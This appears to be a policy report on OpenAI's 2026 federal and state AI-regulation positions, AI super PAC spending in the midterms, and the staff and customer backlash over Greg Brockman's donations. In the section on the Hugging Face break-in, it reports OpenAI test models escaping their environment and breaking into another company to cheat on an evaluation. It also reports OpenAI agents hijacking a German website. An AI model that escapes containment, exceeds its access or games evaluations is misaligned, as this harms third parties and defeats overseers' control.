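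In return for these duties, Congress would override state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks", including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still make rules on child protection, energy, the environment and AI education. This is far narrower than the 2025 moratorium, and legislators can tell roughly which laws OpenAI wants gone. The timing is less clear, because OpenAI wanted preemption once the federal framework was "in place", which could mean enacted or working. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that state laws could be gone before the federal regime works, a gap critics also saw in the FRONTIER Act.

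OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism," in which states pass similar safety laws first and Congress then adopts their common core. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) presents the California, New York and Illinois laws as steps toward a national standard. This reverses the direction of Lehane's 2025 letter, since Congress would now copy California.

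Reverse federalism still ends in preemption, which is also the aim of a super PAC that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps fund. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argues that OpenAI's positions therefore contradict each other less than they seem to, and that "who holds the pen" stays constant. Stan describes the goal fairly but overlooks how much the proposed rules changed. A federal law with compulsory audits is a much better replacement for SB 53 than a voluntary agreement.

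### The Hugging Face break-in

In July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the models were looking for information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI disclosed the break-in itself. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no California rule had required the disclosure. OpenAI's June blueprint would not have required it either, because the blueprint asked for reports only on incidents "involving deployed models".

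On 21 August OpenAI's global affairs team asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. According to Constantin, OpenAI was the first major developer to call for changes to the law. California's legislature finishes its work on 31 August in even-numbered years, so legislators had only ten days to act on the request.

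OpenAI also defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. A model that disabled its own developer's safety monitoring would not count. The definition might also exclude an incident described in Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. Company officials had known about the incident for weeks without telling the public. In September OpenAI widened its wording to include altering or destroying another organisation's systems, which would probably cover the German case. But it described a duty to notify the affected organisation, and was still working out which other incidents developers should have to report to the federal government.

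### The September statement and the record

On 9 September Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for "mandatory, capability-based" federal regulation and urged Congress to pass it before adjourning. He went further than the June blueprint in one respect, writing that governments should set shared safety bars for "when and how development should slow or stop". In June OpenAI had not wanted the federal evaluator even to block a release.

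Lehane also endorsed four California bills. SB 813 creates a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. SB 1119 would protect children who use companion chatbots, and AB 1864 would make companies that synthesise genes follow federal screening standards. All four had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI's endorsement came too late to help them pass, though it could have made it easier for Newsom to sign them. He signed SB 813 and AB 1405 that same day.

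In the same post, Lehane wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and independent audits in a Massachusetts bill. The dates of that support vary widely.

| Law or bill | When OpenAI publicly backed it |
|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | After Newsom signed it; asked for a stricter version in August 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | After Hochul signed it |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Before the legislature had finished with it |
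| Massachusetts bill | While still under consideration, for its independent audits |
| SB 813, AB 1405, SB 1119 and AB 1864 (California) | Formally, after the legislature passed them |

For SB 53, the claim is true only of the period after the law was no longer in doubt. Lehane's 2025 letter, sent while legislators were still debating the bill, proposed terms that would have exempted OpenAI from the bill's duties. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that OpenAI lobbied against the law, and Constantin that the company "once fought" it. OpenAI never registered as an opponent, so both descriptions go slightly beyond the formal record, but they describe what happened in 2025 better than "has supported" does. A legislator who read only Lehane's post would think that OpenAI had helped pass the bill.

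Lehane was more candid about the four new bills, writing that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before and was doing so "after reconsidering in light of the recent jump in capabilities". He did not say which bills or what OpenAI had disliked about them. The explanation is plausible for the bills on auditing and gene synthesis, because more capable models make outside checks and biological safeguards more important, but it has little bearing on parental controls for chatbots.

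### Support for bills in Congress

The September statement did not name a federal safety bill. Six days later, at a roundtable with lawmakers in Washington, Lehane backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, the House bill by Obernolte and Trahan. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time OpenAI had supported a federal mandate for third-party assessments. OpenAI had already asked for audits in its blueprint, but now it tied that request to a specific bill.

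The Act is stricter than the blueprint. Under the Act, licensed organisations would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework was adequate, as King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, explains. The blueprint's annual audits would mainly check whether developers followed their own frameworks. The Act would also give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. Lehane's partial endorsement leaves open whether OpenAI accepts that power.

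OpenAI endorsed three other federal bills the same day, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Backs Bills In US Congress On AI, Biological Weapon Threats* (2026): the Scale Biology Act, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act and the Web of Biological Data Act. Judging by their titles, these bills are about biological data and research, not the duties of AI developers.

OpenAI also favoured a Senate bill that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were negotiating. Sources told Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that it was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. The senators discussed letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). But Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI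 risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that OpenAI was the talks' strongest supporter, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself. OpenAI's support was consistent with wanting a law quickly or wanting the mildest law available, and outsiders could not tell which was more likely because the senators had not released their draft. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

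OpenAI's known support for federal safety legislation is therefore limited to parts of one House bill and an unpublished Senate draft. Its lobbying report for the last quarter of 2026 is due in January, but it will show at most which bills OpenAI's lobbyists discussed.

### "Speed limits" after the midterms

Shortly before the November elections, Lehane told VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *OpenAI's post-election power play*, that OpenAI would talk "more and more about the concept of speed limits". The journalists described these as mandatory safeguards for the most powerful systems and said OpenAI planned "a more aggressive congressional drive" to go with them.

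On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to exceed shared caps until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The caps would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki did not suggest a level for the first cap or a starting date, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI主动提议给AI发展“限速”，警告2027年AI或开始自我加速* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Altman and Brockman made a similar proposal in a company post, which also did not specify the threshold, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

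These ideas are ambitious, and a cap on training would go well beyond anything in SB 53. But developers would be making these promises to one another, so somebody would need to enforce them, and OpenAI has not yet attached the idea to a bill.

### Why OpenAI may have changed

New evidence of danger explains the August request well. In June OpenAI wanted incident reports only for deployed models, but after two undeployed models broke into another company, it wanted the law to cover undeployed models too. OpenAI also said its next model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work on the model. But OpenAI had backed the Illinois audits and published its blueprint before the break-in, so the break-in cannot have started the change. Altman had also warned Congress about severe risks in 2023, and a company that wanted licences as a precaution shouldn't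 have needed a break-in to accept incident reporting. Still, people often take a danger more seriously once they have seen it, and OpenAI's staff may have too.

Political pressure fits the timing at least as well. The June blueprint appeared a day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week as Obernolte and Trahan's first draft. A company that wanted to shape federal rules had good reason to propose some then. By November OpenAI expected a more hostile Washington. VandeHei and Allen describe its plans as an effort "to get in sync" with the new Congress, though Lehane told them the urgency came from advancing capabilities. Some staff and customers have also asked Brockman to stop funding the super PAC, but no public evidence connects their objections to the company's new positions.

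Reuters noted in September that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors might well value predictable national rules, and Quiroz-Gutierrez suggests that the August request could reassure them after the break-in. But a mandatory slowdown would threaten the growth they are paying for. The offering therefore explains OpenAI's preference for one national standard better than it explains the speed limits.

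The oldest objection is that large firms favour rules their smaller rivals cannot afford. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that monitoring models during development would add costs for "smaller upstarts" and could give OpenAI a regulatory "moat". OpenAI had made much the same point in 2025, when it wanted fewer state rules. Lehane answered in September that federal duties should fall only on "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier. If the law keeps to that, the objection is much weaker, because startups would have no duties until they could afford to comply. The objection would still apply to companies just above the threshold. OpenAI has already added its new safeguards, at what it called "great cost", and naturally wants its direct competitors to bear similar costs.

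Shared caps, by contrast, would bind the leading developers first and let others catch up, unless the first cap sat comfortably above OpenAI's own models, so the cap's unspecified level is important. Kimura conceded that a rule could both protect OpenAI's position and be necessary, and legislators can judge it on its merits without settling the company's motives. Those motives matter more for predicting whether OpenAI will still support the rule once it becomes expensive.

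### How to credit a reversal

OpenAI would best show that it has changed its mind by supporting rules that require it to give something up. It could endorse a complete federal bill by name before a vote and publish every amendment it requests. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power in the FRONTIER Act is a useful test. If OpenAI praised the audits in public while asking sponsors to remove that power, its September statement about stopping development would look like a change of message rather than a change of mind. The company could also publicly disagree with any trade association that opposes such rules on its behalf. An accurate account of its 2025 letter would also help and would take little effort.

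Campaigners have already published terms they could use to judge OpenAI's new position. On 16 September, ARI (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation, joined Consumer Reports, Encode and others in telling Senate leaders that a federal law should at minimum include binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. OpenAI supports the audits. It partly meets the demand for binding standards, since CAISI would develop rules for assessors, but developers would write their own safety frameworks and decide when to release. OpenAI rejects the third term, because its blueprint would stop states from adding to the federal rules on frontier safety.

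A sensible approach is to credit each act from its own date and give more weight to support that arrives while the outcome is uncertain. Companies would have little reason to reverse their positions if they got no credit for doing so. But if their earlier opposition were ignored, they could resist a bill until it passed and then claim credit for it. Under this approach, OpenAI earned credit for SB 315 and for the August request, but little for endorsing bills that were already on Newsom's desk. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. OpenAI will then have a chance to endorse the whole bill before anyone knows whether it will pass.

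## Super PACs in the 2026 elections

In June 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for binding rules on frontier developers. That same month, a political network that OpenAI's president had helped fund was advertising against Alex Bores, a legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. Most of the money came from two rival networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Meta set up its own committees for state elections.

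### Donors and stated aims

Leading the Future, the lead super PAC in a network of political groups, started in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it would spend $100 million to support AI-friendly candidates in both parties and oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back. Its main policy goal is a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of Molly White's campaign finance tracker. It passes money to Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. Another committee, Building the Future, began advertising in mid-October for candidates who favour data centers. The network's dark-money affiliate, Build American AI, campaigns on issues rather than for candidates.

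Four people gave nearly all the money in the super PACs. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026) lists another $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz's firm, but this seems to be the founders' money counted twice, because the lead committee's receipts add up to only about $75 million. In April, the network said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The difference may be pledges or undisclosed gifts to Build American AI, so outsiders can't confirm the figure.

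Meta funds its own committees, and put $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million into a California committee, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker. Both were still dormant in June, while smaller committees for Texas and Illinois had begun to spend. AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026) says the super PACs aim to counter what Meta called a flood of overly burdensome state AI bills. Brian Rice, Meta's vice-president for public policy, complained of a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" in a statement published by Quartz. Meta has told legislators similar things, so this spending is consistent with its public position, as is its refusal to sign the EU's Code of Practice.

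Public First began as a response to Leading the Future. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded its parent, Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports stronger AI safeguards. The nonprofit has three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, and Public First, which works with both parties. At the end of June, Public First Action said it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

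Anthropic is the nonprofit's only publicly known large donor. It gave $20 million in February, and Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million in July. Citation Needed's *Public First* reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the Public First super PAC $1 million of his own money and that five other Anthropic employees gave the network about $2.2 million. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that employees of Google and OpenAI also contributed.

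| Network | Main known donors | Raised | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | $80.8 million by its super PACs | $37.6 million in 50 federal races |
| Meta's committees | Meta | At least $65 million | $1.9 million by late June |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its staff | $80 million by the end of June, by its own account | $23.3 million in 14 federal races by late October |

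Smaller groups joined the pro-regulation side late in the campaign. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supported, and that another new group, Tomorrow Together, had announced $4 million in spending. Leading the Future received no donations in the third quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a further $25 million gift under pressure from OpenAI's staff. A spokesman for the investor Ron Conway, who had given Think Big $500,000, said Conway regretted contributing.

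### The method borrowed from crypto

Leading the Future copied its approach from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry built for the 2024 elections, and the two share a strategist. Fairshake raised a very large sum and made sure politicians knew about it. It then spent heavily against a few candidates who wanted stricter rules on crypto, and also spent money supporting friendly candidates in both parties. Fairshake claimed credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024.

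Most of the friendly candidates Fairshake backed were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) calls this a "back the winners" strategy, which rewards loyalty cheaply and produces an impressive win rate. In 2026 Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. A legislator who hears that the network wins nine races in ten may still fear it, and that fear gives the industry influence over people it never spends money against.

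Leading the Future spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats. Practically all of its $8.2 million in attack spending targeted Bores. Its supportive spending did not always match its aims. According to Hashim and Irwin, it spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. That spending makes more sense as a way to make a friend in Congress than as support for light regulation.

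The advertisements are mostly about subjects other than AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. A Think Big advertisement told voters in Utah that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", while an AI-funded advertisement in Texas praised the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". Particle News found that AI-backed groups preferred to talk about immigration, Donald Trump and health care. This is sensible campaigning, since few people choose a representative for their views on AI policy. But although the candidate knows who paid for the advertisement, a voter who sees it learns nothing about why an AI investor paid for it. A candidate who wins has no mandate from voters for the investor's policy.

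### The primary that cost $21.3 million

Bores, a New York State Assembly member, entered the Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district, a safe Democratic seat. By mid-February Think Big had spent $1.1 million attacking him, and Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent $450,000 in response, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). The New York Times wrote that the industry's super PAC was "trying to make an example of him".

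Both sides spent far more in the last weeks. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' total spending for and against Bores at $21.3 million, more than two-fifths of everything they spent on primaries. On 23 June, Bores finished second to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher.

Most of the money was on Bores's side, so it would be misleading to describe this as the AI industry buying the defeat of a regulator. Citation Needed counts $8.2 million against him and $13.2 million for him. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) puts support for him higher, at $15.03 million, which would take the combined total above $23 million. He may also have had help from DREAM NYC, a separate super PAC. According to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*, a government accountability group said the PAC's ties to his campaign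 were close enough to raise concerns about illegal coordination.

Opponents of regulation also gained little from the winner, Lasher, who had campaigned on AI safety too and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Bores told The Intercept that all the money had drawn more attention to AI.

The attacks may still have worked, since Bores might have won without them. If their purpose was to warn other legislators, the result in one district matters less than whether state legislators elsewhere agree to sponsor similar bills. Those legislators could be deterred or encouraged by what happened to Bores. Writing an AI safety law attracted about $8 million of hostile advertising, but it also brought him at least $13 million of support from donors he would not otherwise have had.

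### Safe seats and contested ones in November

After the primaries, the networks became cautious. Sledge found that, as of late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to competitive general election races. According to Stan, Leading the Future ended up spending about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, reports that Public First had spent nothing on general election races until a few days before 26 October, when its total stood at $1.1 million.

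White found that super PACs from the crypto and AI industries lost none of the races whose outcome was never in doubt, but that most of their spending on competitive races went to losing candidates. This finding combines the two industries, and crypto accounts for about two-thirds of the spending it covers, so it is better evidence about Fairshake than about Leading the Future.

The AI networks' record in contested races was still poor. Leading the Future spent most heavily in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs put $4.8 million into supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan, citing a Fortune tally of the closest races, reports that most Republicans supported by either side of the AI fight lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That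 reading is generous, because Republicans supported by Public First also lost.

We can't tell from these results how much the money mattered. In a safe seat, the favourite would have won without it. There were few bets in the contested races, and the Democrats were winning almost everywhere. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) measures the share of each group's outside spending in the general election that backed winners. The share was 3% for the main Senate Republican super PAC and 4% for its House equivalent, compared with 100% and 91% for their Democratic counterparts. A network that put its largest general-election bet on a Republican would probably have done badly whatever policies it supported.

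Outside money also often backs losers. Across all general election races called by mid-November, 44% of $3.2 billion in outside spending had backed the winner. The side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races, but this doesn't prove that the money helped, because donors also give to candidates who already look likely to win. A better test would compare candidates who received AI money with similar candidates in similar districts who did not, though with so few contested races it would still give only a rough answer.

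AI money may have become a liability for the candidates who receive it. In a poll of Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters of likely voters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew was backed by an AI super PAC. Guardrails Alliance, which opposes Leading the Future, commissioned the poll, and people are poor judges of what would change their vote. Still, Andrews's nickname for Graham suggests that one campaign thought it could benefit from drawing attention to the association. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

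Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election. Any influence it has over the next Congress would show in votes on preemption and frontier safety bills, especially by members who received its money or fear its opposition, and not in a count of election wins and losses.

### What the Delaware companies hid

In May 2026, Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that seeks stricter enforcement of campaign finance law, filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) against American Mission and Think Big. Federal law requires a super PAC to report the name and address of anyone it pays more than $200 in a year, with the date, amount and purpose of each payment. American Mission had reported 94.4% of its spending as payments to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC, and Think Big had reported 96.8% as payments to Lantern Production Consultants LLC.

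Summit Ridge and Lantern were both registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025. Both list mail centers in Nevada as their addresses, and neither has a website. Between them, they supposedly provided polling, research, direct mail, text messages, consulting, and television and digital advertising. New companies with one or two clients seldom provide all of these services. Campaign Legal Center argues that they are clearinghouses that pass the money to the firms doing the work. The complaint covered about $10.5 million. By late October, according to Bot Mutiny, the payments had reached $17.4 million through Summit Ridge and $21.3 million through Lantern.

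In a 1983 opinion, the FEC said Walter Mondale's presidential campaign did not have to list the subcontractors its advertising firm paid, because the firm was separate from the campaign, had negotiated its contract at arm's length and expected to have other clients. On the public evidence, Summit Ridge and Lantern look quite unlike that firm. The FEC has also acted against campaigns that used a vendor to hide a payment, including one that did not want voters to know it had hired a phone-bank company linked to the white supremacist David Duke. But in 2022 three commissioners defended dismissing a similar complaint about Donald Trump's 2020 campaign committee, partly because they thought the rule covered only vendors that merely passed payments on to others. Campaign Legal Center is challenging that dismissal in court.

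Leading the Future has said its tactics are legal. The Federal Election Commission hasn't been able to decide whether they are, because it needs four commissioners to open an investigation or impose a penalty. In May, the political news site NOTUS reported that the commission had had fewer than four for more than a year. It still lacked a quorum in late October.

The arrangement hid which pollsters, consultants and advertising firms did the work and what each earned. It did not hide the donors, whom Leading the Future's super PACs name in their filings, or the candidates they supported and opposed. Details about these vendors help to enforce the ban on coordination, because a consultant who works for both a candidate and a super PAC can carry plans from one to the other. They would also show whether firms that advise an AI company on policy were also working for its president's super PAC.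 In *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, Campaign Legal Center suggests that the vendors may have wanted to avoid controversy, or to keep one party from learning that they had worked for the other. Both explanations are plausible, but they are guesses.

Public First's filings have a more serious gap for anyone studying lobbying alignment than Leading the Future's, which don't show who made the advertisements. Jobs and Democracy PAC's filings don't show who paid for most of its advertisements, because about three-quarters of the $20.74 million it had raised by the end of September came directly from Public First Action, a nonprofit that doesn't name its donors. When Transformer criticised the practice in the spring, the nonprofit declined to comment on its donors.

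### When an executive's gift counts as the company's

Meta's $65 million is clearly part of Meta's policy engagement. Brockman gave to Leading the Future in what he calls a personal capacity, and OpenAI says it is not getting involved in the midterms. That settles the legal question, but not whether the company's lobbying matches its words, because the Brockmans' $25 million is more than eleven times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. A tracker that excluded personal gifts would leave out the largest sum anyone at OpenAI has spent on AI policy, but counting all of them would attribute employees' own politics to their companies.

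Three facts help to show whether an executive's political gift is separate from the company: the donor's role, the recipient's stated purpose and whether the company's policy staff were involved. An executive who sets or speaks for the company's policy is hard to separate from it. A gift to a super PAC devoted entirely to AI rules is harder to call private than a gift to a senator the executive happens to like. Calling the gift private is also not very convincing if the company's lobbyists helped to plan the super PAC.

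| Gift | Donor's role | Policy staff or company money involved | Fair treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman to Leading the Future, $12.5 million | President and co-founder | OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, helped found the network, according to Hashim and Irwin | Count toward OpenAI, listed apart from company money |
| Dario Amodei to Public First, $1 million | Chief executive | Anthropic funds the parent nonprofit | Count toward Anthropic, listed apart from company money |
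| Five other Anthropic employees to Public First's network, about $2.2 million | Technical and research staff | None known | Do not count |

The filings list no role at OpenAI for Anna Brockman, but she gave the same amount on the same day as her husband. A report could reasonably list her gift beside his and let readers decide. The case for leaving out ordinary employees' gifts is clearer, because counting them would put OpenAI and Meta on both sides of the fight. Staff at OpenAI and Google gave to Public First, as did a researcher at Meta.

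Executives have every right to give to causes they believe in, and counting a gift doesn't mean condemning it. A company that disagrees with an executive's committee can easily say publicly which of the committee's aims it rejects and keep its policy staff away. Staying out of the midterms as a company falls short of that. This matters for OpenAI because Lehane wrote in September that it "has supported" the RAISE Act. Months earlier, a network that OpenAI's president had funded and Lehane had reportedly helped to found spent $8.2 million against one of the Act's authors.

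### Anthropic's spending for regulation

News coverage at the time described Anthropic's February donation as money for candidates. A typical headline was Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson later told Transformer that the company had barred the use of the money to influence federal elections (*Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*). In July Anthropic said that neither donation could influence the election of any federal, state or local candidate, and that both paid for public education and policy work.

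The restriction may have had little practical effect. Public First Action's own figures show that by the end of June it had raised three times as much from other donors as from Anthropic, so it could keep Anthropic's money out of elections without spending any less on them. Anthropic's $20 million paid for work that other donors might otherwise have had to fund, which left more of their money free for super PACs. Teaching the public about AI risk in an election year also helps candidates who campaign on the issue, even if no advertisement names them. Amodei's $1 million carries no such restriction, so Public First may use it for or against candidates, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

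Anthropic's spending here is consistent with its stated positions, more fully than OpenAI's is. The company calls for mandatory testing, independent evaluation and a way for governments to block dangerous models, and it funds a group that campaigns for stronger safeguards. It announced both gifts itself, although the law did not require it to.

Campaign Legal Center treats OpenAI and Anthropic alike, as members of a small group whose wealth lets them dominate the debate about how the government should regulate them. This objection applies even to a company that wants strict rules and whose spending matches its stated positions. Anthropic also has its own interests in the outcome. In its July announcement, Anthropic asked for tighter export controls on chips and for action against distillation, in which a rival trains its model on another model's answers. These measures may well be good policy,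 but they would also slow Anthropic's competitors.

Supporters of Public First reply that the other side started the spending. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at UC Berkeley who gave $500,000, told Transformer that he wanted to counteract the industry's political spending and that "the OpenAI/a16z PAC motivated me in particular". Refusing to spend would have left Leading the Future as the only large AI network in the primaries. This is a good reason to have a second network, but a weaker defence of how much that network spent on Bores, which was at least $5 million more than its opponent spent. It doesn't justify hiding donors at all, since Leading the Future's super PACs disclosed theirs.

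A company can act exactly as it says it will and still have more influence over the law than anyone should, so its consistency and its influence should be judged separately. Lobbying alignment measures only consistency, and a high score doesn't address the objection of people who want less corporate money in elections. Anthropic could meet part of that objection without giving less. Public First Action needs its support, so the company could make its next donation conditional on the nonprofit naming everyone whose money it passes to a super PAC.

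## Staff and customers who asked OpenAI's president to stop funding a super PAC

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, were expected to give $50 million to Leading the Future, the super PAC network that spent heavily against Alex Bores. They first gave $25 million. Before the other $25 million arrived, customers organised a boycott of ChatGPT and staff complained to the company's leaders. This is the clearest case so far of people demanding that an AI executive's political donations match the company's stated positions, and they got part of what they asked for.

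### The QuitGPT boycott

Activists started the QuitGPT boycott in early 2026 over a different gift, urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Public records showed that the Brockmans had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. The activists also objected that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement was screening résumés with a tool built on an OpenAI model.

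Many more people joined the boycott after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon. Anthropic had asked the Pentagon for legal guarantees that it would not use the company's models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration refused, and within hours OpenAI announced its own deal, as Fox 4 reported in *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). QuitGPT's organisers say that ChatGPT uninstalls rose by almost 600% afterwards.

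In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with the whistleblower-support group Psst, the boycott's organisers demanded that OpenAI's executives "commit to stopping all donations to Trump and Big Tech SuperPACs" and that the company not allow its AI to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. They said they would end the boycott only once they had verified that OpenAI had met these demands.

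Only the demand about "Big Tech SuperPACs" concerns whether lobbying matches stated safety positions. A gift to the U.S. president's super PAC doesn't contradict anything OpenAI has said about regulating AI, and customers who dislike it are objecting to Brockman's politics. Leading the Future, by contrast, campaigns on AI rules and attacked an author of a safety law that OpenAI says it supports.

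The organisers' participation figures vary widely because they measure different things. The 700,000 figure comes from *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026), an article on the public relations trade site Everything-PR.

| Organisers' figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 17,000, in the first weeks | People who pledged on the website that they had cancelled or would cancel |
| More than 2.5 million, in early March | People who had cancelled, pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott |
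| 700,000, in June | Pledges to cancel |
| 4.5 million, after the Pentagon deal | People who joined through social media or the petition |
| More than 200,000, after the Pentagon deal | Cancellations the organisers think they caused |

The figures in the millions mostly measure attention, since they include people who shared a post and may never have paid for ChatGPT. Psst did not verify the numbers, but it wrote in its introduction that more than four million people had been moved to cancel, well beyond what the organisers told it. Even 200,000 cancellations would be few for a product with 900 million weekly users, although most of those users paid nothing. The organisers also say the cancellations cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. Nobody can check that against a share price, because OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded.

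The same organisers later started QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* campaign, which asks candidates and elected officials to reject Leading the Future's money. More than 50 organisations have joined, including the Sunrise Movement and End Citizens United, and Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Greg Casar and Pat Ryan have signed its pledge. The pledge is partly symbolic, because candidates can denounce a super PAC's advertisements but cannot refuse them. The campaign also says that "ChatGPT & Palantir" built the super PAC, although the backers it names are individuals and OpenAI says it has given nothing.

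### The protest inside OpenAI

OpenAI's leaders had tried to separate the company from the super PACs well before the staff protest. In February, its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, told staff in a memo that OpenAI would not fund political committees or dark-money groups. He told CNN that the company wanted to keep control of its own political spending (Gold, *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*). Employees could still support whomever they liked.

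That did not settle the matter, because Brockman is OpenAI's president. Journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete, quotes Dave Kasten, a Washington AI policy strategist, who told an OpenAI employee online that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. If Kasten is right, the super PAC was undermining OpenAI's own lobbyists whenever it disagreed with them.

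An employee told Transformer that staff pressed Lehane at a tense meeting in May to clarify OpenAI's relationship with the super PAC (*OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). Staff had also expressed disappointment at OpenAI's own support for Illinois's SB 3444, the bill to shield developers from liability. Within weeks, OpenAI withdrew that support and endorsed the much stricter SB 315. Staff may have influenced that decision too, though the order of events alone doesn't prove it.

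On 1 June, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, previewed a public statement for employees, as Lovely (2026) reported in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, a Semafor article based on internal Slack messages. In the statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI said that the Brockmans had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, that OpenAI neither directed the group nor had "visibility into their operations", and that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company’s views." OpenAI also said it had never given to a super PAC, candidate or campaign, and promised to be open about it if that changed.

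Some staff welcomed the statement. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with it and disliked much of what he had heard about the super PAC. Shantanu Jain, another technical researcher, was pleased that employees could now show the statement to congressional staff.

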